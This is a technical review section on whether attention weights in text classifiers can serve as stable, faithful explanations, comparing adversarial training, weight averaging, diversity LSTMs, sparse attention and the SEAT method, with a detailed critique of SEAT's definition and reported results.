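Earlier adversarial methods for text perturbed word embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each word before any other processing. Miyato and colleagues (2016) moved the embeddings in whatever direction raised the loss most. Sato and colleagues (2018) built each perturbation from directions that point towards other words in the vocabulary, so that a person could see which words it resembled. Perturbing an embedding can change every hidden state in the recurrent network, whereas perturbing an attention score changes only the attention weights.

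The table compares these methods on two film review datasets. Its correlations are Pearson correlations between attention weights and gradient size, so they are not comparable with Jain and Wallace's Kendall's τ values.

| Training | SST, F1 | SST, correlation | IMDb, F1 | IMDb, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.793 | 0.652 | 0.888 | 0.788 |
| Adversarial, embeddings (Miyato and colleagues) | 0.796 | 0.647 | 0.897 | 0.838 |
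| Random noise on attention scores | 0.819 | 0.531 | 0.898 | 0.628 |
| Adversarial, attention scores | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.900 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial, attention scores, interpretable version | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.861 |

Random noise accounts for most of the gain in F1, so little of it comes from choosing the worst perturbation. But random noise lowers the correlation, while adversarial perturbations usually raise it. The interpretable version had the highest correlation on all ten datasets, which also covered question answering and inference between sentences.

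Agreement with gradients is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, and Kitada and Iyatomi did not measure whether the attention weights themselves became more stable. They tested robustness by raising $\epsilon$, and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant with their methods but fell with the embedding methods. They admit that perturbation sizes are hard to compare between embeddings and attention scores. Hu and colleagues later included these methods among the baselines for SEAT, their attention vector optimised for stability. Kitada and Iyatomi tested only recurrent models. A follow-up, *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), adds virtual adversarial training, a variant that can also learn from unlabelled text.

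### Averaging parameters during training

To reduce seed variance, Madhyastha and Jain change the optimiser rather than the loss. Ordinary training makes a small, noisy update to the parameters after each batch of examples, and the final model uses the parameters from the last update. Stochastic weight averaging, an existing technique, instead averages the parameters from several points late in training. Madhyastha and Jain's more aggressive version updates a running average of the parameters after every batch. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), it replaces the model's parameters with that average, and training continues from there. A second version updates the average only when the latest parameter change is larger than the mean of the changes recorded since the average was last updated.

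The argument for averaging is that noisy updates scatter around a low point of the loss, so their average lies closer to that point than any single update does. This assumes the loss is roughly bowl-shaped nearby. Averaging does not force models trained with different seeds into the same bowl, so how much it helps has to be tested.

One of the plotted comparisons used convolutional classifiers, which combine each word with its near neighbours. In that comparison, averaging cut the relative entropy (a measure of divergence similar to the JSD) between the attention weights of different seeds by about 60%. The sets of most-attended tokens also became more alike, so averaging did more than flatten the weights. Gradients and LIME explanations became more consistent too, as one would expect if the models themselves had become more similar.

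The paper's headline figure is a 72% reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, not of attention. Mean accuracy changed little on most datasets, but the convolutional model's fell from 87.4% to 85.9% on the diabetes dataset. Madhyastha and Jain did not test whether the more consistent weights were also more faithful.

### Keeping hidden states apart

The adversarial and averaging methods don't address one of the main reasons that attention can change without changing the prediction. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that when all the hidden states are nearly the same vector, every weighted average of them is nearly the same too. Suppose the three words in the film review had classifier contributions of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.6 instead of 2, 1.8 and −1. Any set of attention weights would then give a logit between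 1.6 and 1.7 and a probability between 0.83 and 0.85.

They measure this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

$$\text{conicity}(H)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\Big(h_t,\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_j\Big)$$

A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point the same way. The lowest value to expect is higher for shorter texts, because each vector contributes more to the mean. For $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.23 for 19 tokens and 0.07 for 179. Vectors pointing in random directions gave similar figures, 0.25 on SST and 0.08 on IMDb. The hidden states of trained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in Jain and Wallace's classifiers, had much higher conicity, at 0.68 on SST and 0.69 on IMDb, with a range of 0.43 to 0.77 across all the datasets.

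Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. Their orthogonal LSTM computes each new hidden state $\hat h_t$ as usual and then subtracts the part that points along the sum of the earlier ones, $\bar h_t$:

$$h_t=\hat h_t-\frac{\hat h_t\cdot\bar h_t}{\bar h_t\cdot\bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

Their diversity LSTM replaces this hard rule with a penalty, adding conicity to the training loss after multiplying it by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5. The model can therefore keep some similarity where it helps prediction. This reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24.

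Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated several of the tests that ordinary attention had failed. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially. Removing hidden states in order of attention weight flipped the prediction much sooner on several datasets, but not in paraphrase detection, which requires the whole sentence. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

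The shuffling result is weak evidence. Averages of dissimilar vectors depend more on the weights, so the result follows almost directly from the training objective. It also concerns hidden states rather than words. A better test measured attention on rationales, which are short selections of words from which the model can still make accurate predictions. A separate network chose the rationales for each model. On SST, the rationale received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62% in the diversity LSTM, even though the diversity LSTM's rationales were shorter. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the new heat maps for 62% to 99% of examples, depending on the dataset, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

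Some of the improvement may come from using less context. On SST, accuracy was 79.95% for the diversity LSTM, 81.79% for the ordinary LSTM and 80.05% for a simple network that processes each word separately, without context. On IMDb, the diversity LSTM was barely better than the network without context. Attention already worked fairly well in networks without context, so there may be little reason to use a diversity LSTM for those tasks. Its advantage over them is clearer on Amazon reviews (92.9% against 87.9%) and on a simple question-answering task (100% against 42%). The largest loss was on questions about CNN news articles, where accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the orthogonal one.

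### Adding a score for the word itself

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, accept that hidden states mix words together and add something that does not. The model learns a number $s_x$ for each word $x$ in its vocabulary, the same in every context, and multiplies it into the weighted sum:

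$$c=\sum_t w_t\,s_{x_t}h_t$$

A word such as "gripping" can therefore get a large score for film reviews in general, while its attention weight still depends on the sentence. The simplest of three variants learns one multiplier per word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and sums the elements of the result to get $s_x$. The second variant learns a separate multiplier for each element of the embedding. The third passes the multiplied embedding through a small convolutional filter before summing.

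Chrysostomou and Aletras tested faithfulness by removing words from the input in order of importance until the predicted class changed. They used five datasets and five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. They ranked the words by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. With the product ranking and the simplest variant of their method, the average fraction of words they had to remove fell from 0.32 to 0.17 for additive attention and from 0.41 to 0.21 for dot-product attention. For long hospital records, they had to remove about 44 words instead of 220. F1 stayed about the same in most models.

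The weights alone improved much less. For dot-product attention, the fraction fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, and removing only the top-ranked word changed the prediction in 4.3% of texts, down from 5.4%. The formula suggests that this is because part of each word's influence is now in $s_x$, which the gradient includes but the attention weight does not. A heat map of the weights alone would therefore still be a poor explanation of these models.

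Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the product ranking with three explanation methods that do not use attention, and it needed fewer removals in 40 of 50 cases. The comparison is not quite fair because the product ranking came from models with the new scores, while the other rankings came from models without them. The other methods also generally improved when applied to the new models. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new models changing their predictions after fewer removals, rather than from attention being a better explanation.

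### Exact zeros

Softmax gives every token some weight, however small, which leaves a reader of the heat map to decide what is negligible. Sparsemax, a replacement for softmax, can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to one:

$$w_t=\max(0,\ \tilde a_t-\tau)$$

The scores in the film review are 1.79 for "gripping", 1.10 for "funny" and 0 for "slow". Keeping all three words would require a threshold of 0.63, which would make the weight of "slow" negative, so its weight is set to 0. The threshold for the other two words is $(1.79+1.10-1)/2=0.945$, which gives weights of 0.845 for "gripping" and 0.155 for "funny".

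Softmax and sparsemax belong to the $\alpha$-entmax family, which *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) defines with a parameter $\alpha$. Increasing $\alpha$ makes the weights sparser. Softmax is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and sparsemax is the case $\alpha=2$. At $\alpha=1.5$, the weights for the review are about 0.74, 0.26 and 0. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) replaces softmax with a sparser member of this family in the final layers of a trained vision-language model, without retraining it, on the view that the smallest weights are mostly noise.

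A zero attention weight removes a hidden state from the weighted sum, but other hidden states may still carry information from the word at that position. For example, the hidden state at "gripping" may carry information from "slow". In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly each input word affected each hidden state in BiLSTM and transformer classifiers on IMDb, SST and newsgroup posts. They expressed the spread of influence as an entropy between 0 (a single word has all the influence) and 1 (all words have equal influence). The average was between 0.48 and 0.93 with softmax and between 0.46 and 0.91 with sparsemax, so attending to only a few hidden states does not narrow the explanation to a few words. The influence of the input words on the prediction was also widely spread, even with sparse attention.

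Meister and colleagues used a version of sparsemax with an adjustable sparsity parameter, and they write that importance became more spread out over the input as they increased it. But the correlations they report between the parameter and this spread are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. By their own definition of the parameter, that would mean importance became less spread out, so the result is probably not as bad for sparsity as it looks.

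They also found that attention agreed less with input importance as sparsity increased. Part of this decline is automatic because they measured agreement with Kendall's τ-b, which cannot reach 1 when one ranking has many ties and the other has none. Sparse attention creates many ties because all tokens with zero weight are tied. If only 18 tokens of a 179-token review have any weight, τ-b cannot exceed 0.44, even if those are the 18 most important tokens in the right order.

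The case against sparse attention is weaker than the paper suggests, but its main objection still holds, since sparsity in one layer cannot undo earlier mixing. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Meister and colleagues note that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparse attention helpful on their own measure of how well an explanation conveys a model's decision.

### Sparse attention in pretrained language models

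A transformer that is sparse in every layer mixes less information between tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) produced such models by further training language models that were already trained. They add a gate for each pair of tokens in every head, and the gate opens with a probability given by the logistic function of $q_i\cdot k_j$. A closed gate sets that attention weight to exactly zero. The remaining weights are not rescaled to sum to one, so a head can switch off entirely for a given token, which sparsemax does not allow.

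Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at or below a target. It puts more weight on sparsity when the loss is below the target and less when it is above. With targets slightly above the original losses (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo), GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo 0.44%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The extra training took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo on a single GPU.

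Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components that account for at least 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. To repeat a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual connections. The sparse GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is" mainly through five heads that carried information from "large" to the last position. The original used more than forty heads.

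These results partly answer Meister and colleagues' objection, because having so few connections in each layer makes it feasible to trace which words contributed to a hidden state. However, the sparse model is a poor guide to the original, so a developer cannot simply use it to find out why the original made a mistake. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads overlapped by 40 to 50% between the two versions of GPT-2. The strongest individual connections overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. They expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation, not to preserve it.

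They also measured circuit size, not whether a heat map of the remaining weights ranks input words correctly, so the results are hard to compare with the tests on classifiers. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists sparse attention as a way to make attention patterns interpretable, with the main limitation that a finished model needs further training.

Sparsity may also help with stability. Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, found that transformers often learned faster when each token attended only to its highest-scoring tokens, and that they generalised at least as well. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to neighbours, brought no such benefit. Their analysis links the result to how sensitive softmax is to small changes in its input. That sensitivity depends on the range of the scores, and dropping the low scores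 narrows that range. They did not study explanations, so we don't yet know whether the resulting weights vary less between similar texts.

### Training attention on labelled evidence

The most direct approach is to show the model which parts of the input should matter. *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers* (Bussotti and Papotti, 2025) does this with a module called ATTUN. A fact-checking model receives a claim and perhaps 20 to 40 retrieved passages, most of them irrelevant, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

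For each passage, ATTUN computes the average attention between the passage and the claim (or the whole input) in every head of every layer. It divides each average by the corresponding figure for the claim itself, and a linear classifier trained on human labels uses the results to predict whether the passage is useful. The total loss is the fact-checking loss plus a multiple of the classifier's error, so training also adjusts the parameters that produce the attention weights. The module changes attention through this shared training, not by overwriting weights at prediction time, although Bussotti and Papotti describe it as modifying attention directly.

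Bussotti and Papotti report gains of up to 51% in finding relevant passages and up to 18% in accuracy. The 51% gain is on Feverous, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini, a general language model asked to pick out the evidence, had an F1 score of 0.49, while DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, reached 0.74 with ATTUN. Comparing two ways of training DeBERTa is more informative about attention. When Bussotti and Papotti trained the fact-checker first and the passage classifier separately, F1 was only 0.46. Ordinary attention therefore carried much less information about which passages were relevant than attention trained for the purpose.

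The 18% figure is the largest accuracy gain, from 0.67 to 0.79, achieved on scientific claims by RoBERTa, another BERT-like encoder. On other datasets, RoBERTa gained between 0 and 0.08. Phi-4 mini, which generates text one token at a time as current chatbots do, gained at most 0.03. Bussotti and Papotti suggest that hidden states in such models drift further from their original tokens, so attention shows less reliably which evidence the model used.

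The labels used to train ATTUN record which passages people consider useful, so agreement between them and its passage scores measures only plausibility. As in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, training on these labels could change the attention weights without changing what the model relies on. The gains in accuracy suggest that the training does change how some models use the evidence, but a more direct test would be to remove the passages marked as useful and check whether the verdict changes.

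## SEAT, an attention vector optimised for stability

Hu and colleagues set out the properties that a good substitute for raw attention should have. It should be stable, and it should keep the predictions and the most important tokens of raw attention. They then train a vector, SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention), to have these properties. They object that earlier adversarial training does not constrain the new weights or predictions to stay close to the original ones.

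### The definition

SEAT applies to the pooled classifier, where the prediction is $y(x,w)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\sum_t w_t h_t)$ for a text $x$ with attention weights $w$. The substitute $\tilde w$ replaces $w$ in the sum, and the definition leaves the hidden states $h_t$ and the classifier $\theta$ as they are. It has three conditions, which must hold for every text:

$$\text{Closeness of prediction:}\quad D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w),\,y(x,w)\big)\le\gamma$$

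$$\text{Top-}k\text{ overlap:}\quad V_k\big(\tilde w(x),\,w(x)\big)\ge\beta$$

$$\text{Stability:}\quad D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w),\,y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for all }\lVert\delta\rVert\le R$$

In the closeness condition, $D_1$ is any measure of the difference between two predictions, and $\gamma$ is the largest difference allowed. The substitute weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three-word film review changed the prediction by a TVD of 0.095, so they meet the condition for $\gamma=0.1$ but not for $\gamma=0.05$. Different weights, such as 0, 0.943 and 0.057 in the review, can give the same prediction, so Hu and colleagues are mistaken when they write that $\gamma=0$ would make the substitute identical to raw attention.

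In the overlap condition, $V_k$ is the top-k overlap between the substitute and raw attention, $k$ is the number of top tokens compared, and $\beta$ is the smallest share of those tokens that the two vectors must have in common. The argument for this condition is that people read an attention vector by its ranking, so a substitute with the same leading tokens explains as much as the original. At $\beta=1$, the two vectors have the same $k$ leading tokens, possibly in a different order.

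In the stability condition, $\delta$ is a perturbation added to the substitute, with one number per token. $R$ is the perturbation's maximum length, $D_2$ again measures the difference between two predictions, and $\alpha$ is the largest difference allowed. A larger $R$ or a smaller $\alpha$ makes the condition stricter. The perturbed vector need not be a valid set of attention weights, so its entries can be negative and may not sum to one.

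Hu and colleagues want SEAT to be robust to new random seeds, noise in the token vectors and changes of wording. They consider it too hard to model each of these directly, so they treat them all as noise added to the attention weights, which all three disturb. They reason that a prediction robust to any such noise will also be robust to its causes.

This argument has two gaps. First, substituting a synonym or using a new seed also changes the hidden states, which the condition holds fixed. Second, the condition limits how much a change in the weights can alter the prediction, but not how much a change in the text can alter the weights. A trivial edit could completely rearrange the heat map and still meet the condition if the prediction barely depends on the weights. According to the abstract of the conference version, neither the attention nor the prediction will change much, but the definition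 covers only the prediction.

A more basic problem is that the overlap condition takes raw attention as the standard of a good explanation. If a trivial edit changes the leading tokens of raw attention, a substitute with $\beta=1$ must change its leading tokens in the same way. The substitute also reproduces misleading weights. For example, if it copied the leading tokens of the classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of gender words, it would leave those words out too.

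### Turning the definition into a training loss

Hu and colleagues turn the three conditions into one quantity to minimise:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\ \mathbb E_x\Big[D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w),y(x,w)\big)+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w)+\lambda_1\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R}D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w),y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb E_x$ is an average over texts, $L_{\text{top-}k}$ is a penalty for poor overlap with raw attention, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the stability and overlap terms. The experiments use $\lambda_1=1$, $\lambda_2=1000$ and $k=7$. The limits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ no longer appear because the formula penalises violations instead of forbidding them. A trained vector may therefore break the conditions on some texts, even if it does well on average.

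To compute the maximum in the formula, Hu and colleagues search for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, using projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking neural networks. Each step moves $\delta$ in the direction that increases $D_2$ fastest, then shortens it to length $R$ if it has become longer. In the three-word review, the words contribute 2, 1.8 and −1 to the logit before weighting. With $R=0.1$ and Euclidean length, the perturbation that lowers the logit most is about −0.070, −0.063 and 0.035. It changes the weights to 0.530, 0.237 and 0.135, and the logit falls from 1.64 to 1.35. The published algorithm averages the gradient over a batch of texts at each step, which gives one perturbation for the whole batch. This attack is weaker than the definition allows, because the worst perturbation differs from text to text.

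The overlap condition is harder to train for because top-k overlap is a count. In the film review, the substitute weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 have a top-2 overlap of 0.5 with the raw weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the substitute's weight on "funny" rises from 0.2 to 0.29, the overlap stays at 0.5. It jumps to 1 only when "funny" overtakes "slow". The gradient of the overlap is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent cannot use it to increase the overlap.

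Hu and colleagues therefore replace the overlap with a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that tends to fall as overlap improves:

$$L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w)=\frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{t\in S_w}|w_t-\tilde w_t|+\sum_{t\in S_{\tilde w}}|w_t-\tilde w_t|\Big)$$

$S_w$ contains the top $k$ tokens of raw attention and $S_{\tilde w}$ those of the substitute. The loss adds up the differences in weight over each set and ignores tokens that are in neither, because their weights do not affect the overlap. By using both sets, the loss penalises tokens that wrongly drop out of the top $k$ as well as those that wrongly enter it. In the example, the differences are 0.1 and 0.1 over "gripping" and "funny", and 0.1 and 0.2 over "gripping" and "slow". Their total of 0.5, divided by 4, gives a loss of 0.125.

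The surrogate only roughly tracks overlap. Substitute weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 have the same loss of 0.125, but their top two tokens are correct, so their overlap is 1. The loss also penalises any change in the size of the leading weights. Since $\lambda_2$ is 1000, training strongly pushes the substitute to copy those weights as well as their ranking.

Each round of training runs the inner search, then takes a gradient step on $\tilde w$ to reduce all three terms. The published algorithm has minus signs that would make the step *increase* the stability and overlap terms, which is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the formula above. The algorithm also updates $\tilde w$ as if it were a free vector, but a substitute has to give weights for new texts, so in practice training must adjust the parameters that compute $\tilde w$.

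Hu and colleagues use binary cross-entropy for both $D_1$ and $D_2$, and this choice may matter more than it seems. The cross-entropy between two identical predictions is zero only if both are exactly 0 or 1. It is 0.44 for two predictions of 0.838 and about 0.008 for two of 0.999. The stability term therefore rewards confident predictions as well as stable ones.

### Tests with noise, synonyms and new seeds

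Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on two-way classification with three encoders: a plain recurrent network (RNN), a BiLSTM and BERT. The recurrent encoders had a single layer and a hidden size of 128. In all three, SEAT replaced the attention weights of one pooling layer on top of the encoder. It did not replace the attention heads inside BERT.

The four datasets were SST and Rotten Tomatoes (both short film reviews), a set of posts labelled for hate speech, and one labelled for emotion. The texts averaged about 20 tokens, except in the emotion dataset, where they averaged 91. The six baselines were raw attention, two methods that train against perturbed word embeddings, and Kitada and Iyatomi's three methods for perturbing attention. Hu and colleagues implemented all the baselines themselves.

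The noise test added random noise to the embedding of one token in each text and compared the attention weights and predictions before and after. The table gives the results on SST for the smallest noise radius, 0.001.

| Encoder | Attention | JSD of weights | TVD of predictions, as printed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | Raw | 0.019 | 19.566 | 0.811 |
| RNN | SEAT | 0.000000275 | 1.099 | 0.813 |
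| BiLSTM | Raw | 0.027 | 18.640 | 0.809 |
| BiLSTM | SEAT | 0.000000018 | 0.777 | 0.802 |
| BERT | Raw | 0.005 | 2.605 | 0.912 |
| BERT | SEAT | 0.000000277 | 0.036 | 0.907 |

If the change is spread evenly over the tokens, a JSD of 0.005 means that each weight changes by about 20% of its value. For SEAT with BERT, the corresponding change is about 0.15%. F1 hardly fell. On the other datasets, BERT's F1 fell from 0.721 to 0.713 for emotion and from 0.845 to 0.841 for Rotten Tomatoes, and rose from 0.493 to 0.545 for hate speech. All these F1 scores may be slightly too high, because Hu and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training.

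The same test shows how adversarial training affects the stability of attention weights, which Kitada and Iyatomi did not measure. In these results, the training often made the weights less stable. With BERT on SST, the baselines trained on perturbed embeddings or attention had JSDs between 0.005 and 0.267, compared with 0.005 for raw attention, although the baselines' predictions were much more stable.

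SEAT's JSDs are so small that they are hard to interpret. When the noise radius rose from 0.001 to 0.05, the JSD of raw attention in the BiLSTM on SST rose from 0.027 to 0.258. SEAT's went from 0.000000018 to 0.000000010, so fifty times as much noise had no visible effect. Two of SEAT's JSDs in the appendix are slightly negative, which is impossible for a JSD, so SEAT's values are probably no larger than the rounding error. The weights hardly respond to noise, but a vector that gave every token the same weight would be just as stable.

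The table also has TVD values near 20, although TVD cannot exceed 1. Reading them as percentages would explain this, but it does not fit the paper's worked examples. In one example, noise changes raw attention's prediction from 99.9% negative to 99.9% positive, which is a TVD of 0.998, but the printed value is 2.321. For two other methods in the same example, the prediction changes from 99.9% to 97.9% negative, but the printed values are 0.04 and 0.001. No single conversion factor fits all three. The figures may still rank the methods correctly, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

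In the synonym test, Hu and colleagues replaced one, two or three randomly chosen words in BERT's input with their closest synonyms. In their example, "This film is just plain horrible" becomes "This movie is just plain terrible". The prediction of the model with raw attention changes from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive, while the SEAT model still gives 98.9% negative. Replacing one word gave raw attention a JSD of 0.315 across all of SST and 0.628 on the emotion dataset, the latter close to the maximum of 0.69.

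SEAT's reported JSD on SST was 0.00000155, but this number probably does not come from the synonym test. For SEAT and every baseline except raw attention, the JSDs on all four datasets are the same whether one, two or three words are replaced, and they also match the JSDs for embedding noise with a radius of 0.05. Four different experiments would not produce the same figures to three digits, so someone seems to have copied the noise results into the synonym tables. Only the raw-attention figures are usable, and they confirm that raw attention is unstable. That leaves little evidence beyond the illustration that SEAT withstands synonyms.

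The seed test used only the RNN. Hu and colleagues trained several models from different seeds and chose one as the reference. For each text, they plotted the largest JSD between the reference model's attention weights and those of any other model. Raw attention varied a lot on SST and the hate speech data. SEAT's divergences were smaller and less spread out on those two datasets and on Rotten Tomatoes. Hu and colleagues give plots instead of averages for this test, and claim no improvement on the emotion dataset.

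### Overlap, faithfulness scores and the ablation

The surrogate loss fell during training on every dataset, but the paper gives only one figure for actual top-k overlap with raw attention, 93% on SST and Rotten Tomatoes. With $k=7$, the two sets of top tokens differ by about half a token on average. SEAT therefore keeps most of the top tokens. However, an SST text averages only 19 tokens, so the top seven make up more than a third of it, and a random choice of seven would overlap by about 37%.

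Hu and colleagues tested faithfulness with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and sensitivity, and SEAT did better than raw attention on nearly all of them. With BERT on SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.003 to 0.497 and sufficiency fell from 0.310 to 0.000. With the recurrent encoders, many comprehensiveness scores are between 2 and 7, although a fall in probability cannot exceed 1. These scores may be changes in logits, but the paper defines the score by the model's output and does not explain the scale. The same column of numbers is also headed IMDb in the main text and "Emotion" in the appendix.

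The BERT result is hard to reconcile with the overlap figure. If SEAT and raw attention share 93% of their top seven tokens, removing the top seven deletes nearly the same words in both cases. The rise in comprehensiveness from 0.003 to 0.497 would then have to come mostly from how the retrained model reacts to missing words, rather than from a better choice of words. Word choice could still explain the rise if the test removed only one or two tokens, since the order within the top seven can differ. Testing both rankings on the same model would distinguish between the two explanations.

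SEAT also lowered sensitivity, from 0.009 to 0.004 for BERT on SST, which counts as an improvement. But if the important tokens are nearly the same, the lower score means that a well-chosen perturbation can flip the SEAT model's prediction more easily, even though the model withstands random noise better.

In an ablation, Hu and colleagues trained models with and without the stability and overlap terms of the loss and tested them on SST with a noise radius of 0.01. The table gives the results for BERT.

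| Terms in the loss | JSD of weights | TVD, as printed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (raw attention) | 0.140 | 2.617 | 0.003 | 0.310 | 0.912 |
| Stability only | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.280 | 0.909 |
| Overlap only | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.000000249 | 0.028 | 0.497 | 0.019 | 0.909 |

The stability term alone made the predictions far more stable but hardly changed the stability of the weights. This is expected, because the definition's stability condition covers only predictions.

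Surprisingly, the overlap term alone made the weights much more stable and improved both faithfulness scores. Hu and colleagues attribute this to SEAT inheriting the explanatory value of raw attention, but raw attention has a comprehensiveness of only 0.003 (first row of the table), so SEAT cannot have inherited 0.210 from it. Something else about training with a fixed target must be responsible, and the paper does not investigate what.

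The ablation also contains errors. Two of the four rows for the BiLSTM repeat the JSD, TVD and F1 of two adversarial baselines from another table. The full method with the BiLSTM has a JSD of 0.028 in the ablation but 0.000000163 in the main results for the same dataset and noise radius. Raw attention in BERT likewise has a JSD of 0.140 in one table and 0.004 in the other. The general pattern for BERT may be right, but the individual numbers are unreliable.

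### Where the stability can come from

The three-word review shows what the stability condition can achieve. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the substitute changes the logit by

$$\sum_t(\tilde w_t+\delta_t)(\theta\cdot h_t)-\sum_t\tilde w_t(\theta\cdot h_t)=\sum_t\delta_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

The substitute $\tilde w$ has cancelled out, so if the hidden states and the classifier stay fixed, as they do in the definition, the logit is exactly as sensitive with any substitute as with raw attention. The largest possible change in the logit is $R$ times the length of the vector of contributions $\theta\cdot h_t$. For contributions of 2, 1.8 and −1, that length is 2.87, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the logit by up to 0.287.

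The choice of substitute can affect only the last step, in which the logistic function turns the logit into a probability. The function is steepest at 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1, so the same change in the logit changes the probability less when the model is more confident. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.043 with the raw weights, by 0.059 with the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and by 0.034 when all the weight is on "gripping". The last option is the most stable, but only because it raises the prediction from 0.838 to 0.881. The closeness condition limits how far a substitute can raise the prediction to gain stability.

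A large gain in stability must therefore come from changes to the hidden states or the classifier, or from more confident predictions. In BERT, for example, better weights alone could hardly have reduced the TVD from 2.605 to 0.036, because noise in the embeddings also alters the hidden states. Training probably changed the rest of the network too. It may also have made the predictions more confident, as cross-entropy would encourage. F1 would not show this because it depends only on which class the model chooses.

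The explanation depends on how the hidden states change. For the earlier case of nearly identical hidden states, with contributions of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.6, the table compares the largest change in the logit for a perturbation of length 0.1 before and after this change in the hidden states.

| Contributions of the three words | Any perturbation | Perturbations that keep the sum of the weights at one |
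|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.8, −1 | 0.287 | 0.237 |
| 1.7, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.283 | 0.008 |

Real attention weights always sum to one, so the last column is the relevant one for seeds, noise and edits. There, similar hidden states make the prediction almost perfectly stable because they make the attention weights irrelevant. The definition also allows perturbations that change the sum, and similar hidden states help little against those. Smaller contributions do help, but they move the logit closer to zero, which conflicts with the closeness condition unless the prediction was already uncertain.

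Spreading the attention scores far apart can protect a model against Kitada and Iyatomi's perturbations. But Hu and colleagues add their perturbation after the softmax, so spreading the scores does not reduce its effect on the logit.

### Should a prediction depend on its attention weights?

Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output, and they counted this against attention as an explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues likewise treated a larger change as an improvement. Hu and colleagues instead want the output to stay the same when the weights change. The two goals cannot both be right for changes of every size.

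The best defence of SEAT is that the changes differ in size. A shuffle can move nearly all the weight from one word to another, but the stability condition covers only perturbations up to length $R$. It is reasonable to want a prediction that barely moves when the weights change slightly and moves more when they change a lot. The prediction for the three-word review behaves this way without special training. A perturbation of length 0.01 changes the probability by at most 0.004, but moving all the weight to "slow" lowers it from 0.838 to 0.269.

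With a small $R$, the stability condition also discourages very long word vectors, which are harmful because they can let a model use words with almost no attention weight, as one of Pruthi and colleagues' models did. A change in such a word's weight can decide the prediction even when it is too small to see in a heat map, and the condition would penalise that heavily.

This defence works only if $R$ is small, and Hu and colleagues do not say what value they used. They also describe $R=\infty$ with $\alpha=0$ as the ideal, which cannot be right. If perturbations of any size must leave the prediction unchanged, every contribution $\theta\cdot h_t$ has to be zero. The logit is then zero, and the model gives every text a 50% chance of being positive. Even if the perturbed weights had to sum to one, all the words in a text would need the same contribution, and the attention weights would not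 affect the prediction.

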